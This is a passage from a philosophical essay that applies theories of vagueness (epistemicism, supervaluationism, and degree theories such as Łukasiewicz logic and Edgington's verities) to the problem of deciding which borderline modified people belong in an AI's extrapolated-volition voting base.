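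Some philosophers doubt that these credences make sense. Nicholas Smith thinks that we can't even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair. Hartry Field thinks it would be irrational for a man to worry that he crossed the line into old age a moment ago. An epistemicist can answer that someone who is certain, for each possible threshold, that it is not the right one should be willing to bet against every one of them. But if there is a threshold, they will lose one of those bets, so they should give each possibility at least a small probability. The argument works only on someone who already accepts that there is a threshold, which Smith and Field dispute.

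Stephen Schiffer thinks that the usual rules of probability fail for vague statements. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer says we should be as confident that he is both as that he is each one separately. One way to extend this rule to the example is to be as confident in "group 2 is human and group 3 is not" as in its less certain half, which gives 0.6 instead of 0.4. Doing this for every cut-off gives six figures that add up to 1.8, so they can't be probabilities. The calculations above therefore depend on there being exactly one correct cut-off, as epistemicists believe.

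### A line with no rationale

The main objection to using the epistemicist's line is that nothing seems to justify it. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty describes a zygote that grows in an incubator into a child who can survive alone. At some point we give the growing human a higher moral status than a cat, and he asks whether this happens at a particular millisecond.

Mara's case raises the same doubt. Two women could differ by one artificial neuron and fall on opposite sides of the line, so that one has a vote on the future and the other doesn't. Arbital's reasons for including people, such as their ability to object, apply equally to both. The line falls between them because of how a community happened to use the word "human", and it would have fallen elsewhere if its speakers had talked slightly differently. The builders might even get a different base by writing their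 instructions in another language, since its nearest word for "human" has its own history of use.

Philosophers have raised similar objections to epistemicism about moral words. In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu argues that sharp but unknowable moral boundaries would conflict with the idea that moral facts give us reasons. He also thinks it unjust for a tiny difference to decide whether someone deserves blame. Hawthorne discusses this objection using an example from Schoenfield, in which a father called Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. If there is a sharp boundary, then at some point looking away for one more nanosecond takes him from doing nothing wrong to doing something wrong.

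Hawthorne replies that this isn't a special problem for epistemicists. Since Darryl may look away for one second but not for five minutes, ordinary logic implies that there is some number of seconds for which he may look away, but not one second longer. Nobody knows that number, so anyone who accepts these facts and the usual rules of inference has to accept that there is a moral truth nobody knows. Critics who find this intolerable should say which rule they would give up, and Hawthorne complains that Constantinescu and Dougherty don't offer a replacement. He also rejects the idea that we should never treat two almost identical people differently, because applying it repeatedly along a row of people, each almost identical to the next, would require us to treat everyone in the row alike.

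He also argues that an unknowable fact can guide action. Darryl can know there is a chance that looking away would be wrong, worry about it and take precautions. The builders do much the same when they assign credences to the five groups. Hawthorne adds that there's little point in deliberating for long over a case you know is borderline, because you won't discover the answer. This suggests that once the builders have reasonable credences, they should stop looking for the line and decide how to act on those credences.

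These replies are good, but they defend only the existence of the line. Someone might accept that English draws a hidden boundary around "human" and still ask why it should settle who has a vote. Darryl has no choice about whether permissibility matters to what he should do, but the builders choose which word to put in their instructions. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, asks whether it is ever rational to want something vague for its own sake. If it isn't, the builders shouldn't care for its own sake whether Mara is human. They should care about more specific things, such as what she wants and how excluding her would affect her, and use "human" only as a rough guide to those things.

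Counting expected votes removes some of the unfairness. If the builders are almost equally confident that each woman is human, the two women's votes have nearly the same weight. The hidden line still exists, but one woman no longer gets a full vote while the other gets none. Builders who aim to match the true base can't make this adjustment, because they have to act on a single guess about the result.

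### From sharp obligations to sharp personhood

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues in a blog post that some of these boundaries must be sharp because morality is. He starts from the idea that moral obligation overrides every other consideration about what to do. If "moral obligation" had several acceptable precise meanings, each would presumably name a different property, and only one of these could override all the others. He concludes that only one meaning is acceptable, and that any vagueness about our obligations must be ignorance.

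He then applies this to persons. If it were unsettled whether Mara was a person, it would be unsettled whether we owed her the respect due to persons. Since our obligations are always settled, it must be settled whether she is a person. Pruss suggests the argument may cover every vague word, because people can use any such word in a promise. A man with a little hair who has promised to become bald must remove some of it if and only if he is not yet bald. Likewise, if the builders have promised a vote to every human, they must count Mara if and only if she is human. So "human" would have a sharp boundary too.

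Pruss considers the reply that "overrides" is also vague, and that we could make it precise together with "obligation" so that obligation is overriding on each reading. He rejects this because it loses the force of the original idea, that morality simply does override convenience. But someone more confident that personhood is vague than that obligation overrides everything in this strict sense can instead conclude that some obligations are unsettled, and accept a weaker version of the claim that obligation overrides.

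A commenter on the post doubts that obligations are vague even in the epistemicist's sense, because it is hard to believe that people could change what is obligatory by using the word "obligatory" a little more freely. On Williamson's theory, a word is vague only if its meaning shifts with small changes in use like this. Pruss suggests in reply that the uncertainty might come entirely from the words people use in promises and commands. If so, whether the builders owe Mara a vote depends on the exact word in their promise, and they could have avoided the uncertainty with a more precise promise.

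### Thinking like an epistemicist for practical purposes

Builders who don't believe there is a hidden boundary could still reason as epistemicists do. In "When to Think Like an Epistemicist", Matthew Mosdell argues that people have good practical reasons to think as though vague words had sharp boundaries, and that doing so doesn't commit them to believing the boundaries exist.

This approach suits people who have to produce a list or a decision. Treating the six cut-offs as the only possibilities, exactly one of which is correct, lets the builders use ordinary logic and keeps their credences consistent. But if no sharp line exists, builders who count expected votes can carry on as before if they treat the numbers as weights that they have chosen for the five groups, though they would need a reason for those weights other than the chance that each group is human. Builders who want to match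 the true base would have no true base to match, and the figure of 0.6 would not be the probability that they have chosen correctly.

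## Supervaluationism: what holds on every acceptable boundary

Supervaluationists think none of the six cut-offs in the voting example is the correct one. The way people use "human" settles the clear cases, such as Mara with no artificial neurons, but not the middle of her row. There is no hidden line there for a more capable AI to find, so the builders should ask which results come out the same wherever one could acceptably draw the line, rather than bet on where it lies.

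Fine worked out the theory in detail in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), and Keefe defends a form of it in her book *Theories of Vagueness* (2000). Fine later proposed a different approach in *The possibility of vagueness* (2017), which treats vagueness as a feature of a range of cases rather than a single case.

### Sharpening a vague word

Fine thinks of vagueness as a shortage of meaning. He illustrates it with an invented word, "nice", defined so that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The definition doesn't settle whether 14 is nice, so there is no answer for mathematicians to discover. Anyone can complete the definition by deciding whether each of 13, 14 and 15 is nice, and there are eight ways to do so.

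Each completed definition is a precisification, which for "human" is a full list of who counts. A precisification is admissible if it respects the word's meaning and its clear cases, so every admissible list includes unmodified people and none includes teapots. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification, and superfalse if it is false on every one. "Group 3 is human" is neither supertrue nor superfalse, because it is true on the cut-offs after groups 3, 4 and 5 and false on the other three.

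Most supervaluationists add that truth is supertruth. Timothy Williamson, who rejects the view, explains the reasoning in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* (2018). If "human" had one intended boundary, a statement would be true when it was true on that boundary. Supervaluationists think there is no intended boundary, and that how people use the word settles only which statements are supertrue and which are superfalse. "Group 3 is human" is then neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

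Fine argues for the truth-value gap from the premise that making a word more precise should not overturn truths already stated with it. Someone could sharpen "human" to make "Group 3 is human" true, or to make it false. If the sentence were already true or already false, one of these sharpenings would overturn a truth, so it is neither. An epistemicist can reply that one of the sharpenings moves the word's hidden boundary and so changes its meaning without anyone noticing. The argument will mainly persuade people who already doubt that such a boundary exists.

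According to *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007), David Sanford, and later Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore, raised an older objection to the method itself. They ask how anyone could learn what a vague word means by studying precise words that nobody uses. Fine answers that part of understanding a word is knowing how one could make it more precise. People who understand "human" can see that a line somewhere among the neuron replacements would make the word more precise, and that a line between left-handed and right-handed people would not.

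### Statements that link borderline cases

Each of the five groups can be in or out, which gives 32 possible lists. Most are absurd, such as one that includes group 4 and leaves out group 2. If the more modified of two people in the row is human, so is the less modified one, even when neither is clearly human. This rule leaves only the six lists in the voting table.

Fine calls such links penumbral connections, after the penumbra, or borderline zone. Some connect two borderline cases of one word. For example, if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs. Others connect different words, and Fine uses these to argue against treating "indefinite" as a third truth value. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, because one could sharpen both words to make it true. "The blob is pink and red"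 is false, because nothing can be both. Yet both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", so the values of the parts can't determine the value of the whole. Fine thinks the same argument counts against most theories with more than three values, including those based on degrees of truth.

The argument applies to instructions for an AI. Suppose the builders tell it to give every human a vote and every "post-human" a guardian, and that everyone in the row is exactly one of the two. A woman in group 3 is a borderline case of both. She should get either a vote or a guardian, but not both, and on every admissible precisification she does, because the boundary of "post-human" moves with the boundary of "human". With three truth values, "she gets both" and "she gets neither" would each be indefinite, though both should be false.

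The AI therefore has to hold the boundary fixed within any one calculation. If it gives votes to groups 1 and 2, then those groups are also the modified people whose well-being its filter on hostile wishes protects, and the people whom every other clause about humans covers. An AI that used a narrow boundary for votes and a wide one for protection would not be following any precisification of its instructions. An ambiguous word, by contrast, can change meaning within a sentence, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Scrooge walking along the bank on his way to the bank.

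### Running the vote on every boundary

Varzi describes the method as running the ordinary evaluation once for each precisification and relying on whatever all the answers have in common. For CEV that gives a procedure:

1. List the admissible boundaries of "human".
2. For each one, extrapolate and combine the wishes of the people inside it.
3. Act on whatever all the runs agree on.

Z wins all six runs, with results from 700–300 to 700–400, so the AI does Z without anyone having to decide who is human. Between X and Y, X wins on the three narrowest boundaries and Y on the three widest, so the procedure returns no answer. It doesn't return odds either, because supervaluationists don't think there is an unknown fact about which boundary is correct, so winning on three boundaries out of six doesn't give X a 50% chance of being right.

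The runs can still give the same answer to parts of the question. If X and Y would both stop people from being turned into paperclips, every run supports preventing that, and the AI can prevent it while the rest of the question stays open. On every run, it is also true that Y wins if and only if group 3 is human.

The procedure has an advantage for the modified people. When Z goes ahead, they can't complain that they would have stopped it if the AI had counted them, because one of the runs counted them all. It also protects them from some hostile wishes. If some clear members want to reverse group 3's modifications by force, the filter allows that wish on the boundaries that exclude group 3 and blocks it on those that include it. Because the runs give different results, the AI does not act on the wish. But the same rule can leave modified people without help. If the people in group 5 need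 rescuing and the clear members don't much care, the narrowest run won't support a rescue, so the AI won't attempt one.

### Reading a gap as a "no"

Builders could undo all this with a small change in the wording. Compare three instructions:

- Count everyone who is human.
- Count everyone of whom it is true that they are human.
- Count everyone except those of whom it is false that they are human.

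These come to the same thing in ordinary speech, but not for a supervaluationist. "Group 3 is human" is not true, because it has no truth value, so the second instruction leaves group 3 out. It leaves out the other four groups too, and X wins by 42. The third instruction includes all five groups, because "is human" isn't false of any of them, and Y wins by 58. Only the first instruction leaves the question open. An engineer who recorded whether it was "true" that each person is human, and treated everything else as a no, would have chosen the narrowest boundary without meaning to.

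Critics regard this as a fault in the theory, because it seems part of the meaning of "true" that "Mara is human" is true if and only if Mara is human. According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), Keefe accepts that some statements of this form are not true. She thinks the usual arguments for them are circular because they assume that there are no truth-value gaps. She may be right, but people who write instructions will go on assuming that there are none.

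A similar slip can occur in the AI's reasoning. Take Mara halfway along her row:

1. Suppose that Mara is human.
2. If that is true, it is true on every admissible boundary, so she is definitely human.
3. Therefore, if Mara is human, she is definitely human.
4. But she is a borderline case, so she is not definitely human.
5. Therefore she is not human.

Starting from the supposition that she is not human, the same steps prove that she is. Supervaluationists have to reject one of the steps, and Fine rejects step 3. "Mara is definitely human" follows from "Mara is human", in the sense that whenever the second is supertrue, so is the first. But "if Mara is human, she is definitely human" isn't supertrue, because on the boundaries that include her the first half is true and the second half is false. So a supervaluationist of this kind can't always suppose one thing, derive another, and conclude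 that if the first is true, so is the second. Mathematicians use this rule constantly. Keefe replaces it with a weaker rule, and Weatherson objects that her replacement rules are too weak to prove even that if *p*, then *p*.

Varzi prefers instead to call an argument valid if, on each boundary taken separately, true premises lead to a true conclusion. Step 2 then fails, because Mara can be human on one boundary without being human on all of them, and the ordinary rules of logic still hold. An AI that follows the procedure above reasons in Varzi's way, because each run assumes one sharp boundary and uses ordinary logic, and the AI compares boundaries only after the runs are over.

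### Boundaries that merely overlap

The six cut-offs give nested lists, each containing all the shorter ones, because the only doubt was how much modification is too much. "Human" is also unsettled over which features matter, and lists based on different features need not nest.

Suppose the 1,000 clear members have both human parents and living human bodies. Fifty uploaded people had human parents and now run as programs. Fifty synthetic people, built by scientists from artificial cells, have normal bodies but no parents. The clear members still split 521 to 479 in favor of X. The uploaded people all want Y, and the synthetic people all want X.

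| What makes someone human | Members | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent and body together | 1,000 | 521 | 479 | X by 42 |
| Descent | 1,050 | 521 | 529 | Y by 8 |
| Body | 1,050 | 571 | 479 | X by 92 |
| Either one | 1,100 | 571 | 529 | X by 42 |

The base defined by descent and the base defined by body both include the clear members, but each also includes 50 people whom the other leaves out. Neither is wider than the other, so they can't both fall on a single scale from strict to generous.

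Nobody can run a separate extrapolation for every possible line among billions of neurons. In the original example, checking the narrowest and widest bases is enough. All the modified people there want Y, so each wider boundary is better for Y than the last, and if the two extreme bases agree, so do all the bases between them. Here the narrowest and widest bases both choose X by exactly 42 votes, but a base between them chooses Y, so checking only the extremes would miss the disagreement. The margin condition still protects Z because it already allows for the worst possible selection of borderline beings, whether or not the lists nest.

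The overlapping bases also show that the rule about more and less modified people was too simple. A synthetic person has had no modifications, and an uploaded person has had nearly all of them. If descent matters, the uploaded person is human and the synthetic person is not, even though the uploaded person is more modified. The rule holds between people like Mara, who started out in the same way. A builder who wrote it into the software as a general truth about humans would rule out the descent reading without considering it.

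Supervaluationism handles this kind of case rather well because it needs only a list of acceptable readings, which don't have to lie along a scale. Fine's rule is that a statement is true if it is true on every reading, and he applies it whether descent and body are two ways of sharpening a vague word or two senses of an ambiguous one. He compares an ambiguous word to several pictures laid on top of each other, and a vague one to a single unfinished picture with notes for completing it. "Human" looks more like the unfinished picture, since hardly anyone has had two senses in mind and chosen between them.

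### A last human, but nobody in particular

The best-known objection to supervaluationism concerns the last stage in Mara's row at which she is human. If we set aside the reading that goes by descent, on which she is human at every stage, and assume that each admissible boundary falls somewhere among the replacements, then there is a last human stage on each boundary. So it is supertrue, and therefore true, that for some number *n* Mara is human with *n* artificial neurons and not human with *n* + 1. But this is not supertrue of any particular number, because the number is different on each boundary. A program could answer "yes" when asked whether there is a last human stage, but have no answer when asked which stage it is.

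Supervaluationists escape the sorites argument by rejecting its premise that one neuron never makes a difference. The premise is false on every acceptable boundary, since on each of them some neuron does make a difference. Fine suggests that it seems true partly because the neuron that makes the difference varies from boundary to boundary. The worry is that this amounts to the epistemicist's sharp line. When pressed, supervaluationists add that they don't really mean there is a sharp threshold, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a concern about their honesty.

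In *Vague, So Untrue*, Braun and Sider make the objection more exact. They think our ordinary idea of truth requires a true "there is" statement to have a true instance and a true "either/or" statement to have a true half. Supertruth requires neither. If a patch is on the border between pink and red, and no other color is a candidate, "the patch is pink or the patch is red" is supertrue although neither half is. They also think this statement doesn't sound true, since people naturally ask which color the patch is and nobody can answer.

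Fine's reply uses an ambiguous sentence. John goes to the river bank to fish and never goes near a money bank. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever bank the speaker meant, although neither half is true in both senses. Few people think ambiguity refutes the law that everything either is so or is not so, and Fine sees no reason why vagueness should. The comparison isn't decisive. The encyclopedia reports Michael Tye's rejoinder that a sentence nobody has disambiguated would have had a truth value only if someone had done so. In Weatherson's account, Keefe holds that a "there is" statement can be true without any particular instance being true. She adds that we may be unwilling to assert some of these statements for practical reasons even though they are true.

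A case from Braun and Sider helps show how much the objection matters to an AI. Goldfinger makes James Bond draw a card, and its color decides how Goldfinger will try to kill him. If it is red, Bond must face a bull, and if it is pink, he must drink poison. Bond is a skilled bullfighter and carries an antidote. The card is on the border between red and pink, and Bond is relieved, because it is red or pink and he'll survive either way. Here "it is red or pink" sounds quite acceptable, but Braun and Sider say it stops sounding acceptable once someone asks how Goldfinger will decide which color it is.

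The question about Z is like Bond's in that every boundary gives the same answer, so it does no harm to reason that one of them must apply. The procedure doesn't depend on the disputed claim that supertruth is truth. Braun and Sider reject that claim and think that vague sentences are, strictly speaking, never true. But they accept that we can reasonably assert a sentence when it is true on every legitimate reading and the differences between the readings don't matter. Builders could agree with all their criticisms and still act on Z.

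Somebody has to choose between X and Y. "The base chooses X or Y" is supertrue, but neither "the base chooses X" nor "the base chooses Y" is, and the AI can carry out only one of the two. If it does nothing, it takes a course that no run recommended, because neither X nor Y leaves things as they are. One can defend doing nothing as the default, given that Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave alone matters on which people don't cohere. But the builders would be adopting that default for reasons of their own, since supervaluationism has no rule for combining runs that disagree. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, finds the same difficulty in choices that depend on whether a future person will be oneself.

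### Who decides which boundaries count

The argument so far assumes that the builders have the list of admissible boundaries. Fine explains "admissible" only by saying that a precisification has to be appropriate to the word's meaning, and officially he treats admissibility as a basic notion. Weatherson complains that Keefe says little about it beyond requiring that precisifications respect penumbral connections and noting that "admissible" is itself vague. Varzi calls the question of which precisifications are admissible notoriously difficult, and cites Michael Dummett's remark that the hard work begins here.

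Philosophers who discuss heaps only need to know that there is more than one admissible boundary, but the builders of an AI need to know which boundaries are admissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we judge ways of making a word precise by how simple, conservative and fruitful they are, and the best balance can mean giving up some cases that used to be clear. That would be dangerous when deciding who counts as human. A rule that only people with unedited genomes are human is simple and easy to test, but it would exclude everyone whose doctors had edited out a disease risk from the extrapolation base. Supervaluationists would call the rule inadmissible because it gets clear cases wrong, but someone still has to decide which cases are clear.

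Because the procedure requires agreement on every boundary, anyone who can add a boundary can block a result by adding one on which it fails. Suppose again that there are 2,000 people in group 5 instead of 20, and that they all oppose Z. Z still wins on the five narrower boundaries, by 700 to 380 at worst, but it loses on the widest by 700 to 2,380, so the AI doesn't do Z. Whoever decides whether the widest boundary is admissible therefore decides whether the AI does Z, even if nearly everybody thinks that boundary is eccentric.

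Adding a boundary can shorten the list of things on which the runs agree but never lengthen it. People who want the AI to leave the world alone therefore have a reason to defend strange readings of "human", and people who want it to act have a reason to call those readings absurd. In the choice between X and Y, the side that wants X must rule out the three widest boundaries by getting group 3 classed as clearly not human, while the other side needs groups 1 to 3 classed as clearly human. The people who disagreed about who is human now disagree about who is clearly human.

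If the builders required agreement on only most boundaries, the result would depend on how finely they divide the row. If they split group 5 into two groups of ten, there are seven boundaries and Y wins on four of them, although nobody in the example has changed. Supervaluationists give no weights to precisifications, so they can't count a boundary for less because it is far-fetched. They must either exclude it as inadmissible or let it block a verdict on its own.

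### Agreement between boundaries and agreement between people

The supervaluationist's requirement that a result hold on every acceptable boundary resembles CEV's requirement of coherence, since both let the AI act only where there is agreement. Coherence is agreement among the members of one base about what they want, while the supervaluationist's test requires agreement among the results that different bases would produce.

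A result can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the clear members favor a proposal by 560 to 440 and all 100 borderline people oppose it. The proposal wins on every boundary, by 560 to 540 at the closest, so it passes the supervaluationist's test. But only 51% to 56% of the members want it, depending on the boundary, which is not strong agreement. In the other direction, 70% of the clear members want Z, but the runs disagree about it if the AI requires two-thirds support. Whether the runs agree about Z therefore depends on the voting rule inside each run, and supervaluationism offers no way to choose that rule.

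People who disagree may come to agree if they learn more and talk for longer, and CEV extrapolates them partly in that hope. More knowledge won't remove the disagreement between boundaries, because even when the AI knows everything about Mara's neurons and about English, the runs that include her will still give different results from the runs that exclude her.

Coherence also depends on how strong people's wishes are, so a strong wish held by a few can outweigh a weak one held by many. The verdict on each boundary has no strength, so the verdicts on other boundaries can't outweigh it. Yudkowsky also made it easier to rule out a future than to steer people into one, but the supervaluationist's rule makes no such distinction. If there are six acceptable boundaries and the verdict on five of them is that the AI should stop a disaster, the AI still doesn't stop it. Builders who share Yudkowsky's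 caution could relax the rule for prevention, but they would first have to decide how many boundaries are enough.

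## Degree theories: being human to some degree

On each of the six boundaries in the voting example, a modified person is either wholly human or not human at all. Degree theorists could instead say that "Mara is human" is true to degree 0.4, where 1 is completely true and 0 is completely false. The builders of an AI would then have a number for every modified person where supervaluationism left a gap, but they would still have to decide how to use it.

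The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh described fuzzy sets, which a thing can belong to partly, and Goguen (1969) developed the idea in *The logic of inexact concepts*. Machina (1976) then argued in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness* that the right logic for vague statements was one the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had already devised, apparently with probabilities in mind.

Machina's example is a gardener called Horatio, who soaks a flower bed, throws some petunia plants on top and leaves them there. Machina thinks that to some degree Horatio planted petunias and to some degree he didn't. This isn't uncertainty, because we know exactly what Horatio did. It is also different from failing but coming close. If a few crows are white, "All crows are black" is plainly false, even though people might call it nearly true.

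### The Łukasiewicz rules

Suppose *p* is true to degree *a* and *q* is true to degree *b*. The rules are:

- "Not *p*" has degree 1 − *a*.
- "*p* and *q*" has the lower of the two degrees, min(*a*, *b*).
- "*p* or *q*" has the higher of the two, max(*a*, *b*).
- "If *p*, then *q*" has degree min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*).

Suppose group 1 is human to degree 0.9 and group 3 to degree 0.4. Then "group 3 is not human" is true to degree 0.6, "both groups are human" to degree 0.4, and "at least one of them is human" to degree 0.9. "If group 3 is human, so is group 1" is completely true, but "if group 1 is human, so is group 3" is true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5.

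When every degree is 0 or 1, these rules are those of ordinary logic. Machina chose the rule for "and" so that a conjunction is never truer than its less true part. The rule for "if" was harder to choose. Logicians often treat "if *p*, then *q*" as "not *p*, or *q*", but then "if Mara is human, she is human" would be only half true when Mara is half human. Machina wanted a conditional to be completely true whenever *q* is at least as true as *p*, and otherwise to fall short of complete truth by the difference between their degrees of truth.

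All four rules are truth-functional, meaning that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. This makes the system easy to calculate with, and it is also the feature critics attack.

### How the truth leaks away

Suppose the unclear part of Mara's row has 100 equal steps, and "Mara is human" has degree 1 at stage 0, 0.99 at stage 1 and so on down to 0 at stage 100. Each conditional premise of the sorites argument has the form "if Mara is human at this stage, she is human at the next." If "Mara is human" has degree *a* at the first of the two stages, the premise has degree 1 − *a* + (*a* − 0.01) = 0.99, whatever *a* is.

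1. Mara is human at stage 0. This has degree 1.
2. With a premise of degree 0.99, it follows that she is human at stage 1 to degree at least 0.99.
3. With another such premise, she is human at stage 2 to degree at least 0.98.
4. Each further step lowers the guarantee by 0.01, so after 100 steps it has reached 0.

In general, if *p* has degree *a* and "if *p*, then *q*" has degree *c*, the rules guarantee only that *q* has at least degree *a* + *c* − 1. Machina calls an argument fully valid when its conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. The move to stage 2 fails this test, since it goes from two statements of degree 0.99 to one of 0.98. So one of the most familiar patterns of reasoning (*p*; if *p*, then *q*; therefore *q*) is slightly unreliable for vague statements. Over a few steps the loss is too small to notice. In Machina's example, about baldness, each hair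 lowers the guaranteed degree by one part in 100,000, so it takes about 100,000 steps to reach zero.

This is an attractive account of why people wrongly accept the argument. A statement about every stage is only as true as its least true instance, so "one step never makes a difference" is 0.99 true. Epistemicists and supervaluationists hold that the statement is false, so they have to explain separately why it seems so obvious.

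However, the account depends on the wording. Suppose we say instead that no stage at which Mara is human is followed by one at which she is not. Near the middle of the row, "she is human here" and "she is not human at the next stage" are both about half true, so the claim is only half true. Machina accepts this and thinks the argument is much less plausible in this form. Many people will find the two wordings equally convincing, and for them the theory has explained the appeal of only one.

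### The duplicates objection

Suppose Ana and Bea have gone through identical modifications and are now exact duplicates, each human to degree 0.4. In the statement "Ana is human and Bea is not", the first half is true to degree 0.4 and the second to degree 0.6, so the whole is true to degree 0.4. But it ought to be plainly false, because Ana and Bea don't differ in any way that could make one human and the other not. The rules also make "if Ana is human, so is Bea" completely true, although the first statement seems to contradict it.

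Fine's blob, which was on the border between pink and red, raised the same difficulty. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2025) discusses another version, from Timothy Williamson, who imagines someone drifting off to sleep. At some moment "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true, so on these rules "he is awake and he is asleep" is as true as either. The rule for "or" is also a problem, because "he is awake or he is asleep" should be truer than either half and isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves hedging unexplained. If a man is on the border between tall and average, "he is tall or of average height" is safer to say than either half, but the rule makes it no truer.

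Choosing a different rule for "and" would not remove the problem. Suppose that a less modified man, Cal, is human to degree 0.6. Anyone who counts Ana as human should count Cal too, so "Ana is human and Cal is human" ought to have degree 0.4. "Ana is human and Bea is not" ought to have degree 0. But both statements join a part of degree 0.4 to a part of degree 0.6, so any rule that depends only on the degrees must give them the same degree. For example, one alternative rule takes *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. It gives both statements degree 0, which is too low for the one about Ana and Cal.

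The problem could affect an AI's safeguards. Its builders might tell it to stop if one of two duplicates counts as human and the other does not. An AI that checked this condition with the Łukasiewicz rules would find it 0.4 true of Ana and Bea, even though it treated them identically.

Machina accepts that some contradictions are partly true. For example, Horatio to some extent both planted and did not plant his petunias, "in the same respect, in the same sense, at the same time". Under these rules, no contradiction can be more than half true, and no statement of the form "*p* or not *p*" can be less than half true. Machina agrees that the rules would be wrong if the numbers stood for uncertainty, because someone who didn't know whether Horatio had planted anything would still know that he hadn't both done it and not done it.

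This is a reasonable defense for a single borderline being, who has some of what makes a human and lacks the rest. It is less convincing for duplicates, because "Ana is human and Bea is not" seems to report a difference between them. Machina could reply that the sentence only combines Ana's partial humanity with Bea's partial lack of it. But builders who want to forbid unequal treatment need a sentence that does report a difference, and "one is and the other isn't" is the obvious one.

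### Edgington's verities

Dorothy Edgington, in *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997), kept the degrees and gave up truth-functionality. Her degrees, which she calls verities, measure closeness to clear truth and obey the laws of probability. The verity of "*p* and *q*" is the verity of *p* multiplied by the verity of *q* on the supposition that *p*. If we suppose that Ana is human, Bea and Cal certainly are too. So, as we wanted, "Ana is human and Bea is not" has verity 0.4 × 0 = 0, and "Ana is human and Cal is human" has verity 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

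| Statement | Łukasiewicz degree | Verity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is human | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ana is human and Bea, her duplicate, is not | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ana is human or she is not | 0.6 | 1 |
| If Mara is human at stage 50, she is human at stage 51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| At every stage, if Mara is human, she is human at the next | 0.99 | 0 |
| There is a last stage at which Mara is human | 0.5 | 1 |

Edgington compares the sorites argument to a lottery. With 1,000 tickets, each statement "this ticket will lose" is nearly certain, but it is false that they will all lose. The reasoning from the separate statements to the combined one is valid, but the small doubts add up. As Iacona and Iaquinto explain, the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of 1 by no more than its premises do in total. A valid argument with a hundred premises that each fall short by 0.01 can therefore have a completely false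 conclusion. This lets Edgington keep ordinary logic, which Machina can't.

The comparison with a lottery fails in one respect. Nobody is tempted to believe that no ticket will win, but people are strongly tempted to believe that no single step makes a difference, a general claim with verity 0. Edgington treats the long argument, with its hundred separate premises, as basic, so she has to explain away the appeal of the short one. The Łukasiewicz rules explain that appeal better. On Edgington's account, it is also completely true that there is a last human stage, although each candidate for it has verity 0.01, so she inherits the supervaluationist's "last human, but nobody in particular".

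It is not obvious why verities, Edgington's degrees of closeness to truth, should obey the laws of probability. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington doesn't explain this or say what verities derive from, and they try to derive them from the way our concepts relate to one another in a space. Iacona and Iaquinto instead take the supervaluationist's precisifications and weight each one by how admissible it is, with the weights adding up to 1. A statement's degree is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true, so degrees automatically obey the laws of probability.

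In the voting example, suppose the six boundaries, from narrowest to widest, have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The five groups are then human to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The epistemicist used the same figures as credences, but here the weights measure how well each boundary fits the meaning of "human", and no boundary is the true one. A far-fetched boundary no longer blocks a result on its own, because it can have a very small weight. But people who disagreed about which boundaries are admissible will now disagree about how admissible each one is.

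Iacona and Iaquinto also answer an objection of Williamson's to degrees of this kind. If David is braver than Saul, the objection goes, "David is brave" should be truer than "Saul is brave", so "Saul is brave" could never be completely true. They reply that two clear cases can differ without the word being truer of one than of the other. A person two meters tall is taller than someone of 1.99 meters, but "tall" is completely true of both. Mara's case needs the same reply. She is more modified with a hearing implant than without one, but the implant should not make "human" any less true of her.

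Edgington says that her degrees, which she calls verities, are not new truth-values, and suggests that they describe the same phenomenon as the ordinary "true" and "false" without competing with them. *Verities and truth-values* argues that the two frameworks do conflict, given plausible principles about how they relate. If that is right, builders can't record every person as simply human or not, give "Ana is human" a verity of 0.4, and treat both as accounts of the same truth.

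Verities may especially suit cases like Mara's. Douven's *Verities, the sorites, and Theseus' ship* (2017) applies them to the puzzle of a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time. Philosophers usually classify this as a puzzle about what things consist of, not as a sorites. Mara's row raises both kinds of puzzle, since one can ask of each stage whether she is human and whether she is still Mara.

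### Smith's closeness and his grades of truth

In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Nicholas Smith keeps the truth-functional rules for "not", "and" and "or", and uses a definition of vagueness to argue for degrees of truth. *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness* (Weatherson 2004) quotes the definition from an earlier paper: a word F is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in F-relevant respects, "a is F" and "b is F" are very similar in respect of truth. One artificial neuron makes hardly any difference to Mara, so it should make hardly any difference to how true it is that she is human. A sharp line between true and false would break this requirement somewhere in her row, and Smith argues that only degrees can satisfy it.

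Weatherson observes that Smith never defines the relevant respects precisely. This doesn't matter for "tall", because only height counts, but it is a large part of the difficulty with "human". A synthetic child and an ordinary one are very similar in body but very different in descent, so the definition can't be applied until somebody has settled which features are relevant.

Smith responds to cases like Ana and Bea by limiting what people may do with a partly true statement. Williams (2011) explains the system in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book. A statement with a degree above 0.5 is "inference-grade", good enough to reason from, and one with a degree of 0.5 or more is "assertion-grade", good enough to say. An argument is valid if inference-grade premises guarantee a conclusion that is at least assertion-grade. For any two duplicates, "this one is human and that one is not" has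 a degree of at most 0.5, so nobody may reason from it, and at 0.4 nobody should say it either. In ordinary language, Smith's valid arguments are exactly those of classical logic.

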